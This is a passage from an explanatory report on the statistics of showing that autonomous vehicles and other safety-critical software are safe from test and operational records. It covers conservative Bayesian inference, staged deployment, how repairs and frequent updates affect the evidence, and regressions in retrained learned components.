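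The exposure must include all the running time, and the team has to fix the length of the trial in advance. Ottawa's official average left out the days that were repeated. In a zero-failure trial, the equivalent would be restarting the clock after each failure and reporting only the final clean stretch. A plant that fails every 30 days on average has a 37 per cent chance of a clean month. With three attempts, its chance of at least one clean month rises to 75 per cent, even if the plant has not improved.

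Finally, the trial has to resemble the service that follows it. Morton and colleagues assume that testing covers the operating domain uniformly, and they warn that favouring some scenarios can lead to wrong conclusions. This condition is the hardest to meet, and the difficulty of meeting it is the main weakness of starting small.

### Why testing cannot reach the rarest failures

The most critical systems would need far more running time than any trial could provide, even with more funding. Civil aviation aims for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this target is reasonable because it still leaves roughly a 10 per cent chance of such a failure somewhere in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft contains many critical systems. Under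 the zero-failure bound, supporting a claim that a system meets the target requires three billion failure-free hours, or about 340,000 years with a single test system.

Butler and Finelli reach a similar result by calculating how long engineers would wait to see a failure. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is 1.14 million years with one copy on test and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They add that few projects could afford to test more than ten copies.

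Developers normally repair each fault they find, so the failure rate falls as testing goes on. They could extrapolate this trend to estimate how many repairs a program needs, but finding the remaining faults could still take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the data of an earlier software experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 repairs would bring the program to the standard for flight control, but the last of those faults would appear so rarely that finding it would take about 340,000 years.

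Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first, and removing each of the rarer faults that remain improves the failure rate only slightly. In the command-and-control software they describe, the total testing time was 22 times the expected wait for the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130. They also cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Extrapolating from past failures usually assumes that every repair works and adds no new fault, which nobody should take for granted in a safety-critical system.

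The limit is less severe for systems that rarely have to act. Butler and Finelli calculate that the million-year wait shrinks to 1.3 years if a system receives one input a day and a laboratory can test each input in a tenth of a second. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is similar, because it acts only when something else has gone wrong. A flight control computer, which handles ten or more inputs a second, and a shuttle's camera software receive inputs too often to benefit.

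Some researchers try to learn more from each test by choosing the tests carefully. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) proposes that testers draw a sample from scenarios calibrated to real human driving. If the vehicle passes every sampled scenario, they calculate how confident they can be that it can avoid collisions across the whole range. The calculation treats a pass as evidence about similar cases, such as the same manoeuvre with a slightly smaller gap. Littlewood and Strigini reject this kind of reasoning for software, because a program can handle two inputs correctly and fail on one between them. Generalising to similar cases seems reasonable for braking distances, which change smoothly with speed, but much less so for a camera program that may fail to detect a pedestrian in front of one particular hedge.

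The two 1993 papers show that testing alone can't establish that flight software meets its numerical target, but they don't show that the software is unsafe. Regulators have responded in different ways. Western aviation authorities accept evidence that the developer followed demanding practices and don't ask for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good engineering and, separately, for independent checks that include statistical testing. It can ask for statistical testing because a nuclear plant has several layers of protection, so no single layer has to meet a target as extreme as the aviation one.

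### Adding what the assessor already believes

If testing alone isn't enough, the assessor needs to combine it rigorously with other evidence, such as design analysis and simulation, and can do this with Bayesian inference. Before the trial, the assessor assigns a probability to each possible failure rate. These probabilities, called the prior, are then updated according to how well each rate predicts the results.

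A full prior assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, but no engineer has evidence that detailed, so analysts often choose a mathematically convenient curve. The choice hardly matters when the data include plenty of failures, but it can largely determine the answer after a trial with none.

Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to justify only one statement, such as "I am 90 per cent confident that the vehicle has met its engineering goal." The evidence for it might come from simulation, from verification of a simple emergency-braking system, or from how often similar claims about earlier systems turned out to be true. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence in the claim and reports that result. The assessor's real confidence can't be lower, as long as their complete beliefs agree with the statement.

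For a trial without failures, the worst prior is simple. Call the engineering goal ε (epsilon), the assessor's confidence in it θ (theta), and the rate that the assessor wants to claim p. The worst prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, the highest rate that still meets the goal. It puts the remaining doubt just above p, so that the vehicle only narrowly misses the claim. Clean driving would soon discredit a terrible vehicle, whereas one that falls barely short is the hardest to expose. After n miles without a failure, the guaranteed confidence in the claim is

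θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues apply this to the human fatality rate. They suppose that a company aims to be 100 times safer than human drivers and that the assessor starts out 90 per cent confident it has succeeded, which is odds of 9 to 1. Reaching 95 per cent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, slightly more than double. Driving 69 million miles without a fatality is enough, because a vehicle that met the goal would almost certainly achieve such a record, while one at the human rate would have only a 47 per cent chance of doing so.

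This is a quarter of the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, though "confidence" means something different in each. The reduction comes entirely from the prior belief. If the assessor starts only 10 per cent confident that the vehicle meets the engineering goal, the requirement rises to 476 million miles. However far the vehicle drives, the method never supports a claim of a failure rate below the goal, because the assessor stated no prior belief about lower rates.

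The belief is expressed as a single number, but 90 per cent confidence that a vehicle is 100 times safer than a human driver is a lot to assume. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, without learned components, that can stop the vehicle. That could work for a crane in a fenced yard. Bishop and colleagues doubt that it would work on public roads, where dangerous situations can be hard to detect and resolve, and where stopping isn't always the right response. The method is most convincing where the targets are less strict. If an industrial vehicle must fail less than once in 1,000 miles, and there is 90 per cent prior confidence that it meets a goal ten times stricter, fewer than 1,000 miles without failure are enough, compared with about 3,000 under the classical formula.

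The assessor also has to choose a worst-case prior that suits the question. For example, the most pessimistic prior for judging whether the failure rate is below a limit may be too optimistic for estimating the expected average rate. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing a prior for a different question can make an assessment less cautious than the assessor intended.

### The risk hidden in the remaining doubt

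The same reasoning shows that most of the risk in a new system can come from the small chance that it is much worse than most. In a workshop talk, Strigini (2025) imagined that 90 per cent of new airliner models have an accident on at most one flight in ten million, and the other 10 per cent on one flight in 100. A passenger who boards a new model, knowing nothing more about it, faces an accident risk of up to about one in 1,000, nearly all of it from the 10 per cent.

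Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024) conclude in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* that the risk in early operation hardly changes if developers argue for an even lower accident rate in the safety case but remain just as likely to be wrong. They would do better to reduce the chance of a mistake in the argument, or to limit how bad the system could be if the argument fails.

Safe operation reduces doubt about whether a system is safe enough, but slowly. In one example, an assessor is 80 per cent confident that a system fails on at most one mission in 100,000. Because of the remaining 20 per cent doubt, the assessor needs 1,000 accident-free missions before accepting even a risk of one in 10,000.

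### Starting small

If the largest risk is that the safety case is wrong, it makes sense to find out while few people are exposed. Suppose everyone believes a vehicle is safe, but it has a serious accident every 100,000 kilometres on average. One vehicle driving 10,000 kilometres a month would have one accident in ten months, while a fleet of 1,000 would have 100 in the first month, before anyone could investigate the first few.

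Aircraft makers already work roughly this way. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness (2014)* gives the example of a new airliner that has made perhaps 1,000 test flights, while a successful type may make tens of millions in service. The test flights can't support a prediction for the type's whole life, but they may support one for the first six months with a small fleet. Those six months then provide evidence for a larger fleet in the next six.

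The 2022 paper by Bishop and colleagues turns this practice into a calculation. They calculate the probability that the system will complete a stated amount of future operation without a mishap, rather than its failure rate. The assessor again supplies one belief, which in the simplest case is the probability that the system has no safety-relevant design fault. The method then assumes the worst case for how often the system would fail if it had such a fault.

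A "confidence horizon" is the amount of future operation for which an assessor can be, say, 95 per cent confident of no mishap. It depends on the past record and on the assessor's prior confidence that the system has no fault that could cause a mishap. With 92 per cent prior confidence, the horizon is five times the past clean operation. With 82 per cent, it equals the past operation, and with 50 per cent, it is only a fifth as long. An assessor who wants a horizon 100 times as long as the record needs about 95 per cent prior confidence, so the record adds almost nothing.

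For a fleet of constant size, the horizon converts directly into calendar time. After two months without mishaps, a horizon of five times the past operation covers the other ten months of a one-year pilot. A growing fleet reaches the end of its horizon sooner. If a factory adds vehicles at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of the elapsed time, so after a year without mishaps the same horizon covers only about 17 more months.

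A manager can use this to decide how quickly to expand a fleet. In one example, a pilot fleet of five vehicles runs for two years, and the factory then begins adding ten vehicles a month. The horizon immediately drops to ten months. If the factory instead adds three a month for the first year and then ten, the horizon never falls below about 15 months. The slower start leaves more time to notice a problem before the fleet operates beyond what the evidence supports.

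The same method can guide the first weeks on public roads, where nobody would seriously claim that the software has no faults. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 80 per cent confident that the accident rate is below one in 100 million kilometres and wants 90 per cent confidence that no accident will happen during the tests. After one accident-free month with one vehicle, the assessor could allow three vehicles for a month, and then nine for a month. If all three months pass without an accident, the nine vehicles could continue for about another four months. Bishop and colleagues limit this approximation to roughly the first million kilometres, because beyond that the chance of an accident is no longer negligible, even at a low accident rate.

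They also say when the model stops working. It assumes that the system doesn't change, and a single mishap destroys the confidence built up from failure-free running. It suits a new system, or a machine that should never have an accident, better than a large fleet that will eventually have some accidents even if it is acceptably safe.

### When the early conditions are the easy ones

A cautious operator starts in daylight, at low speed, on a familiar route, and leaves the difficult streets for later. This is a sensible way to limit harm, but it weakens the evidence, because the record comes from easier conditions than the later service will face. Bishop and colleagues warn against using summer operation to predict winter, as Ottawa in effect had to, and note that a single test vehicle can't sample every region that a future fleet will serve.

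A large mileage total can hide how little a vehicle has been tested in particular conditions. Suppose that only 500 of the 50,000 clean miles were on wet roads after dark. For those conditions alone, the bound is one failure per 167 miles. The other 49,500 miles help only if somebody can argue, using evidence from outside the mileage record, that darkness and rain make little difference to this vehicle.

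Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more driving a vehicle needs when it moves to a new city, depending on how confident the assessor is that the new city is no more dangerous. In their example, the vehicle has driven 69 million fatality-free miles in the first city, enough for the 95 per cent claim there. If the assessor is certain, the vehicle needs no further driving. With 99 per cent confidence it needs about 19 million more miles, and with 80 per cent it needs about 170 million.

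This last figure is, surprisingly, more than the 69 million miles that the first city required from scratch. This is because the assessor had a strong belief about the vehicle's own safety in the first city, but only the weaker belief in the second that conditions were no worse. An assessor who can justify the strong belief directly for the new city should do so. Otherwise, the extra miles are needed because the assessor doesn't know how the two cities compare.

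*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a smaller example in which the old record is worth even less. An unchanged vehicle moves from winter to summer in the same city, and difficult scenarios fall from 14 per cent of the total to 9 per cent. The assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer is no worse than winter. Even then, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 failure-free summer ones, and adding more winter driving eventually stops helping.

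Both calculations start from the belief that the new conditions are probably no worse than the old ones. That belief is difficult to defend in staged programmes, which usually move from easy conditions to hard ones. In Zhao and colleagues' model, an assessor gets no guaranteed confidence from the method if they are 90 per cent confident that the engineering goal has been met but no more than 10 per cent confident that the new city is as safe as the old one.

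The case for starting small still holds, but the objection changes how an operator should expand. The confidence horizon was designed for adding shuttles to the same route, at the same hours and in the same weather. Opening a new route or running through the first winter is closer to a new deployment, and should begin with few vehicles. The operator can also seek out hard conditions earlier, during supervised running, when a safety driver can limit the harm. A failure-free winter with a driver aboard would be much stronger evidence for running without one the following summer than a failure-free summer would be for running through the winter.

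## What does a repair do to the evidence gathered before it?

The calculations so far describe a system that doesn't change. But commissioning teams change their systems constantly, because they test them to find and repair faults. After a repair, a team has a long record of the old version and none of the version it wants to put into service.

Evidence gathered before a hardware repair often remains valid. If a corroded connector disconnects the shuttle's camera and a technician fits a new connector of the same type, the vehicle returns to the condition in which engineers tested it, so its earlier running still counts. The repair itself can go wrong, as it did in Ottawa when staff reassembled a train without tightening the gearbox bolts properly. But a mistake of that kind affects one train, and an inspector can find it by checking the bolts with a wrench.

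Design faults take more work to repair. Suppose the motor that closes the shuttle's doors overheats on every vehicle in hot weather. Engineers run the motor until it fails, find the cause, change the design and run it again. They repeat this for the next weakness, and each round changes the design they are measuring.

### Reliability growth

In 1964 James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed a pattern in records from such test-and-fix programmes. When he plotted the number of failures per hour of testing against the total hours, both on logarithmic scales, the points fell close to a straight line. Larry Crow, at the U.S. Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), later turned the pattern into a statistical model, now known as Crow-AMSAA. The expected number of failures in the first t hours of testing is

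N(t) = Kt^β,

where K depends on the equipment and β (beta) describes how quickly it improves. If β is 1, the failure rate stays constant. If β is below 1, failures become rarer as the programme goes on. The failure rate at time t is the slope of the curve, Kβt^(β−1).

Suppose K is 1 and β is 0.5. The team can expect 10 failures in the first 100 hours, and by then the equipment fails about once every 20 hours. After 10,000 hours the team has fixed about 100 failures, and the average time between failures has risen to 200 hours. To reach 1,000 hours between failures, the programme would need 250,000 hours of testing and about 500 repairs. A manager can use the curve to judge whether the budget is large enough to reach a target.

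The curve shows improvement only if fixes, on average, remove more failures than they add. That average is good enough for planning, since a few bad fixes among a hundred good ones barely change the curve. But the decision to put people in the vehicle depends on the version they will ride in, and the latest fix to that version may have added more failures than it removed.

Zhao and colleagues make this objection to using growth models for driverless vehicles. They had earlier fitted such models to 51 months of Waymo's published disengagements, occasions when control passed from the software to the human driver. They found the forecasts useful for planning road tests but reject them as evidence of safety, partly because a disengagement count also depends on how alert and trusting the drivers were, and partly because a model that extrapolates past improvement can't detect a bad update until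 the next failure.

Even then the signal is weak. Suppose the equipment in the example has reached an average of 200 hours between failures, and the next fix adds a fault that cuts this to 40. The next failure will come after 40 hours on average. But equipment that still averaged 200 hours would have an 18 per cent chance of failing within 40 hours, so the team could easily attribute the early failure to bad luck.

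### Counting a failure against the repaired system

*Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) discusses a nuclear utility's software-based system for shutting down a reactor in an emergency. The design required the system to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000, a modest target because the reactor had other protection, including a simple secondary system without software. The licence depended on qualitative arguments, but the utility also volunteered to run 5,000 simulated emergencies, all of which the system had to handle correctly.

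The classical zero-failure bound requires 4,603 demands without failure for 99 per cent confidence. Littlewood and Wright's Bayesian version requires 4,602, starting from a uniform prior, which treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the test.

If the system failed during the test, the regulator would insist on a repair, since nobody would license a reactor protection system with a known fault. The regulator proposed to then treat the repaired software as new and set it the same test again. The developer would get no credit for the successful demands before the failure, but Littlewood and Wright object that the proposal also ignores the failure itself. A system that fails on its first demand gives the regulator reason to suspect poor workmanship or a difficult problem, and a fresh start discards that information.

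Their alternative counts every failure and gives the repair no credit. After j failures in N demands, the assessor's belief about the failure probability p is proportional to p^j(1 − p)^(N−j). Testing may stop at the smallest N for which this belief puts at least 99 per cent of its weight below one in 1,000. With no failures, the condition reduces to 0.999^(N+1) ≤ 0.01, which gives 4,602. With one failure, it becomes

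0.999^(N+1) + (N + 1) × 0.001 × 0.999^N ≤ 0.01,

which gives 6,635 demands in total. The equivalent classical figure is 6,636.

The total is the same whenever the failure occurs, so an earlier failure leaves more testing to do. If the system fails on demand 1,000, the repaired version must get through 5,635 more demands without failing. That number rises to 6,634 if the failure comes on the first demand, and falls to 2,033 if it comes on the last demand of the original test. The second test is longer than the original test only if the failure came before demand 2,033.

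Littlewood and Wright don't recommend a discount for a late failure, though some regulators might accept one. They argue that a bound on the failure probability is the wrong target for a safety-critical system, because it does not limit how bad the system might be in the remaining 1 per cent of cases. They prefer to require a stated probability of no failures over a stated number of future demands. To compare the two rules, they set the second at about 99 per cent confidence of no failure in the next 46 demands, so that 4,602 clean demands would just satisfy either rule.

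| Failures so far | Total demands, bound on failure probability | Total demands, no failure in the next 46 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 4,602 |
| 1 | 6,635 | 9,229 |
| 2 | 8,402 | 13,855 |
| 3 | 10,041 | 18,481 |

Under the second rule, one failure roughly doubles the total number of demands required. The chance of a failure in the near future depends on the average failure probability, which under a uniform prior is (j + 1)/(N + 2) after j failures in N demands. A first failure doubles the numerator, so the total number of demands must roughly double to bring the average back down. Even if the failure comes on the last demand of the original test, the repaired version must complete 4,627 more, slightly more than the original test required.

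Littlewood and Wright defend giving the repair no credit, though this may seem unfair to a developer who has removed a real fault. They argue that nobody knows how much that fault contributed to the failure probability. The limited data on individual software faults suggest that their contributions vary by several orders of magnitude and can be very small, so removing one may barely reduce that probability.

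Their model is also too lenient, as they acknowledge, because it assumes that the failure probability stays the same throughout, whereas a bad repair could raise it by any amount. This is a serious weakness for the bound-based rule. A repaired version that failed once in 1,000 demands would have a 13 per cent chance of getting through 2,033 demands without failing, compared with a 1 per cent chance of passing the original test. The prediction-based rule is much safer, because the test after any failure is always longer than the original one. The repaired version therefore has to pass at least the original test without credit for demands handled before the repair, and the earlier failures still count against it.

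### Restarting, carrying over, or something in between

The main advantage of restarting the count after a repair is that the regulator doesn't have to assume anything about how the repaired version relates to the old one. Whether a project can do this depends on how long the testing takes. If a simulated reactor emergency took ten minutes, a single test rig could run 4,602 of them in 32 days. A vehicle maker that had to start 275 million miles of driving over after each repair would never finish.

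Carrying over all the evidence after a repair requires the least new testing. Morton and colleagues do this in the basic version of their model for scheduling road tests, which assumes a constant rate of hazardous events and adds up all the tests and events so far. The assumption is harmless if the repair replaced a connector, but if it changed the braking software, tests of the old version are counted as evidence for the new one without justification.

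Most developers would prefer to carry over some of the record because they believe the new version is no worse than the old. Regulators already accept arguments of this form. The U.S. Food and Drug Administration gives simplified approval to medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one on the market, and French railway law requires a changed system to be "globally at least equivalent" in safety to its predecessor. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues noticed in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (2020) that nobody had worked out what an assessor can conclude from such a belief.

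They express it as a probability c that the new system's failure probability is no higher than the old one's. If the old system is known to fail with probability p, the worst case for the new system's expected failure probability is

1 − (1 − p)c.

Suppose the old system fails once in 1,000 demands and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. The worst case for the new system is about one failure in ten demands. At 99 per cent confidence, it is still about one in 90. These figures are so high because the assessor has set no limit on how bad the new system could be if it is worse, so the formula has to treat it as failing every time in that case.

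Direct testing quickly corrects this extreme pessimism, since a system that always fails would fail on the first demand. Under the formula Littlewood and colleagues give for updating such a belief, 100 demands without a failure reduce the worst case at 90 per cent confidence from one in ten to about one in 700. A short test of the new version therefore adds a great deal to a long record of the old one.

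The same work warns that reusing beliefs about the old system as the prior for the new one, which seems cautious, can make an assessment too optimistic even when the assessor is certain that the new system is better. Suppose the old system was equally likely to fail once in ten demands or once in 1,000, and the new version has an improvement that changes the first possibility to once in 50 and leaves the second alone. After 50 clean demands, an assessor who reuses the old beliefs expects about one failure in 650 demands, because a system that failed once in ten would almost certainly have failed by then. The correct figure for the new version is about one in 160, because a system that fails once in 50 is harder to detect and could well have survived the test.

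Zhao and colleagues combine the record from before a change, the record from after it, and the assessor's confidence that the vehicle is no less safe after the change. Their calculation for a vehicle that moves to a new city applies unchanged to one that gets new software. An assessor who is 80 per cent confident that the new version is no worse than the old would still require about 170 million fatality-free miles on the new version, even after 69 million on the old one.

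More driving on the old version doesn't remove this doubt. At 80 per cent confidence, their worst case gives a 20 per cent weight to the possibility that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one just misses the target. Every clean mile on the old version is consistent with that possibility, so its record can't raise the guaranteed confidence in the new version above 78 per cent. Past a certain point, more clean miles on the old version even increase the number the new version must drive, because they begin to favour a nearly perfect old version over one that merely met its engineering goal.

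The belief that the new version is no worse therefore needs its own evidence. Zhao and colleagues mention accelerated testing in simulators before each release and libraries of regression tests, which repeat cases that earlier versions handled correctly. They would also accept a prior belief from a reliability-growth model if its high-confidence forecasts had proved accurate in the past, but few people have checked whether growth models meet that condition.

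### What the log records about the failure

A developer could also leave the software unchanged after a failure, attribute the failure to bad luck and ask to continue the trial. Salako and Muhammad calculate how much longer an unchanged system must run before the assessor regains the confidence lost because of the failure. Their example is a safety monitor in a driverless vehicle that repeatedly decides whether to allow the planned movement or intervene. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger.

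Before the trial, the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the monitor meets an engineering goal of about one wrong decision in nine billion. After a long run without failures, conservative Bayesian inference gives 95 per cent confidence in a weaker bound. The monitor then makes one wrong decision, and the assessor's confidence falls. The assessor can then calculate how many further correct decisions would restore 95 per cent confidence in the same bound.

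The answer depends on whether the log records which type of failure occurred and on what the assessor could rule out beforehand. The assessor might know only that no monitor is perfect, so the combined probability of the two types is above zero. Or the assessor might have evidence that every real monitor makes both types of mistake, however rarely, and set a minimum of one in 10^15 decisions for each. Four theorems cover the four combinations. The table gives the results for a monitor that made about 900 billion correct decisions before its first failure.

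| Theorem | Failure type in the log | Assessor's minimum applies to | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not recorded | Both types combined | About 9 billion |
| 2 | Not recorded | Each type separately | About 9 billion |
| 3 | Recorded | Both types combined | No finite number is enough |
| 4 | Recorded | Each type separately | About 10 trillion |

If a fleet of 1,000 vehicles ran day and night and each vehicle's monitor made ten decisions a second, the 900 billion decisions before the failure would have taken nearly three years. Theorems 1 and 2 would then require another 11 days of operation, and Theorem 4 about 32 years.

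To see why no amount of running is enough under Theorem 3, suppose the failure was a false alarm. The assessor's beliefs allow for a good monitor that occasionally misses a danger but never raises a false alarm. In the worst case, all of the assessor's 90 per cent confidence is in a monitor of that kind. A single false alarm then rules out such a monitor, leaving only the possibility of one that falls short of the required bound. Later success can't restore the assessor's confidence, because it can only multiply the probability that the monitor is good, which is now zero.

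Under Theorem 4, the minimum of one in 10^15 means that a good monitor could still have produced the false alarm, though this would be extremely unlikely. A long enough run without failures can outweigh that evidence against the monitor. Under Theorems 1 and 2, the assessor doesn't know that the failure was a false alarm. It might have been a missed danger, which a good monitor does occasionally produce, so the failure is much weaker evidence against the monitor.

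As a result, a developer who keeps poor records gets an easier test than one who keeps good ones. An assessor can't correct this by being cautious within the simpler model, because that model's results are guaranteed to be cautious only for the evidence it uses. Salako and Muhammad propose repeating the calculation for every combination of failure types that the log allows and accepting the lowest confidence. For two failures of unknown type, the combinations are two false alarms, two missed dangers, and one of each. When no failures have occurred, all four theorems give the same answer, so the problem is easy to overlook until the first failure.

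The infinite result is harsh, and it reflects the assessor's stated beliefs more than the monitor. Salako and Muhammad concede that nobody could choose this worst case in advance, since it depends on which failure occurs, but they reply that an assessor could reasonably have held such a belief and that the stated evidence doesn't exclude it. The assessor can avoid the infinite result with evidence that monitors are imperfect in both respects. Salako and Muhammad cite benchmark studies in which even the best pedestrian detectors of the time still made errors. The assessor should write down the minimum for each type of error before the trial starts, because after a false alarm the developer has a motive to argue that all good monitors raise them.

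The numbers are less trustworthy than the comparison between them. Salako and Muhammad call their targets illustrative and don't connect them to accident rates. The model also treats successive decisions as independent. When Salako and Muhammad allow for some doubt about this, confidence first rises as clean decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero, because a very long clean run starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions.

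### Updates every few weeks

The four theorems apply only between significant changes to the software, and Salako and Muhammad count further training and a changed decision threshold as significant. A developer who responds to a false alarm by retraining the monitor can't use the 11 days or the 32 years. The retrained monitor needs a new assessment. Retraining may still be the right decision, especially if the alternative is to keep a monitor with a known fault on the road, but the developer has to justify any reliance on the old record.

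Frequent updates leave little time to build a new safety record. Suppose 100 vehicles average 25 miles an hour, day and night, and receive new software every four weeks. Each version drives about 1.7 million miles. If it has no crashes, its own record shows with 95 per cent confidence that it crashes less than about once every 560,000 miles, which is close to the human rate for crashes reported to the police. The same comparison for fatalities requires 275 million miles, and a fleet would need more than 16,000 vehicles running day and night to drive that far in four weeks.

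There is even less evidence for any one set of conditions, such as wet roads at night. Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the software version and driving conditions with every logged decision, so that assessors can analyse each combination separately.

Most of the safety case for a frequently updated system must therefore rest on evidence from earlier versions and the belief that no update made the system worse. Small doubts about individual updates add up. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident in each of 13 updates a year, and the doubts are independent, the chance that none made the system worse is 88 per cent. Under Zhao and colleagues' formula, an assessor with only 88 per cent confidence in the year's final version would require roughly 130 million fatality-free miles on that version, even after 69 million on the first. The assessor could ask the developer to combine several small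 changes into one release, which would reduce the number of doubtful steps, and to test that release for longer.

A developer can also separate the parts that change from the part that protects people. If a simple emergency-braking system without learned components stays the same while the driving software improves, some of its record might carry over from one release to the next. Zhao and colleagues accept this as a first approximation, but caution that the driving software determines which emergencies the braking system faces. An update that removes nine common mistakes and adds one unfamiliar one will trigger the braking system less often, but perhaps in a situation it has never had to handle.

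## How do faults in learned software differ from faults in hardware?

An update to a learned component can remove nine mistakes and add one because the component has no separate part for each task. The shuttle's camera program uses the same large set of numbers, called weights, to recognise a cyclist, a pram and a man in front of a hedge. Training adjusts these weights together, so a change meant to help the program recognise the man can also affect how it recognises the pram. Replacing a corroded connector carries no such risk, and correcting a line of code usually carries less of it. The table compares three faults the imagined shuttle might have.

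| | Worn part | Coding error | Learned error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A corroded camera connector | The wrong braking formula for steep hills | A missed pedestrian in front of a hedge |
| Cause | Damp and vibration over time | A programmer's mistake | Too few such scenes in the training data, or a misleading pattern in them |
| How engineers locate it | Inspect and measure the part | Reproduce the failure and trace it to a line of code | Reproduce the failure, then vary the scene to infer the trigger |
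| What the repair changes | One part in one vehicle | The corrected lines and whatever depends on them | Potentially the response to any image |
| How engineers check the repair | Test the new part against its specification | Compare the formula with the physics and rerun old tests | Test on fresh scenes of the same kind, and compare the two versions case by case |
| Vehicles with the fault | One, though others of the same age may follow | All with that software version | All with that software version |

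A learned error, like a coding error, affects every vehicle running the same version, and Waymo's faults around school buses and construction zones were of this kind. Learned software differs from conventional code in how engineers decide what counts as correct. They can check the braking formula against the physics of a hill, but no formula defines what a pedestrian looks like, which is why the developers used training data. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), the Indian edition of an international technical report, lists among the problems of verifying AI the lack of a specification written in advance and the difficulty of separating one behaviour from the rest.

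Engineers can instead specify how often a learned component may be wrong. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, gives the example of a program that detects stop signs. One requirement is to detect a sign, in the right place, in 95 per cent of the camera frames taken within 80 metres of it. A shuttle at 25 kilometres an hour covers that distance in about 11.5 seconds, so at ten frames a second the program has 115 chances to detect the sign and may miss about six. Scattered misses do little harm, but a program could also reach 95 per cent by detecting 19 signs in every frame and never detecting the twentieth. Developers therefore have to find out whether a missed frame belongs to a pattern before they can call it a fault.

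### Repairing a learned component

Suppose the shuttle fails to detect a man in front of a hedge and the safety driver brakes. If the vehicle's logs contain the raw images, the developers can run the same frames through the software and reproduce the failure, which is much harder with a connector that loses contact only on bumpy roads. They can then edit the images to look for the trigger, for example by removing the hedge, brightening the scene or changing the colour of the man's coat.

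This step fails if the log is incomplete. A log that stores only the software's detections, to save space, has no entry for a man the software missed. The developers may also misidentify the trigger. If low sun behind the hedge caused the fault, adding many pictures of hedges at noon will not fix it.

Next they collect similar scenes and label where the people are. Searching months of recordings with the current software for people near hedges finds mostly the people it already detects. Staged scenes can fill the gap, though staff in high-visibility jackets are a poor substitute for residents in dark coats. Labellers make mistakes, especially when a person is half hidden. Even correctly labelled scenes can unbalance the data. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that reinforcing a model with more and more known cases can steer it away from behaviour that is rarer but still real.

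Sometimes the training data lacks a whole category. UL, a certification firm, gives the example of software that fails when a type of animal it was never trained on walks onto the road. The developers might then have to add a category. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), updates that add categories are the most likely to make image classifiers misclassify images they previously got right.

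Once the new data is ready, the developers can retrain the program from scratch on old and new scenes together, or fine-tune it by continuing to train the existing version on the new scenes. Fine-tuning is faster, but a program fine-tuned only on hedges may get worse at everything else. Retraining keeps the old scenes in the data but doesn't guarantee the old behaviour. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) describes how retraining on an enlarged dataset produces many errors on cases that the old version got right, and proposes blending the weights of the old and new versions to reduce these errors.

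Before release, the developers replay old cases to look for regressions. These tests cover only the scenes somebody thought to save, and they become less informative if the developers keep adjusting the training until every test passes. The developers should also keep some of the hedge scenes out of the training data. Otherwise the program may pass only because it has memorised them.

The last step is to release the new version in stages. It might first run in one vehicle without controlling it, while the old version drives, and then control that vehicle with a safety driver aboard. One vehicle may not encounter a man in front of a hedge for months, so a first month without a failure is weak evidence that the repair worked.

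If the new version goes wrong, the operator can return to the old one, but that also changes the system's behavior. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), a study of language models that judge whether search results are relevant, found that reversing a successful upgrade can break substantially more cases than the upgrade did, because doing so undoes everything the new version had fixed.

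### Leaving the model alone

Cutting the hedge may be the quickest repair. More generally, the town can narrow the operating domain, for instance by rerouting the shuttle or running it only in good light. The camera program's weights stay the same, and its record remains valid within the smaller domain.

A limit of this kind works only if somebody notices when the vehicle is outside it. The University of York's *Monitoring RAS operation*, guidance on robots and autonomous systems, recommends identifying the assumptions in a safety case that could become false in service, and monitoring them. One of its examples is the minimum light level that some visual sensors need. Assumptions about a site can also become false over time, for instance when a cut hedge grows back.

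Developers can also put a rule around the learned component. For example, the shuttle might stop for any object that its laser sensor detects within five metres, however the camera program classifies it. Engineers can read and test such a rule like other conventional code. But the rule changes the vehicle's behaviour, even though the camera program stays the same. The shuttle will now stop for a branch that sticks out into the road, and a car may hit the shuttle from behind. Once developers have added ten such rules, engineers also have to work out what happens when two apply at once.

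A monitor can be restricted even further. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) leaves the question-answering model unchanged and adds a veto that can withhold an answer but not replace it, so the veto cannot introduce a new wrong answer. It can still suppress correct ones, and its threshold depends on how many it would suppress on a held-out set of images. The closest equivalent for a moving vehicle is to stop, which isn't always safe.

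### A lower error rate with new errors in it

Suppose the developers retrain the software and run both versions on 100,000 recorded scenes. The old version makes 1,000 errors and the new one makes 800.

| | New version right | New version wrong |
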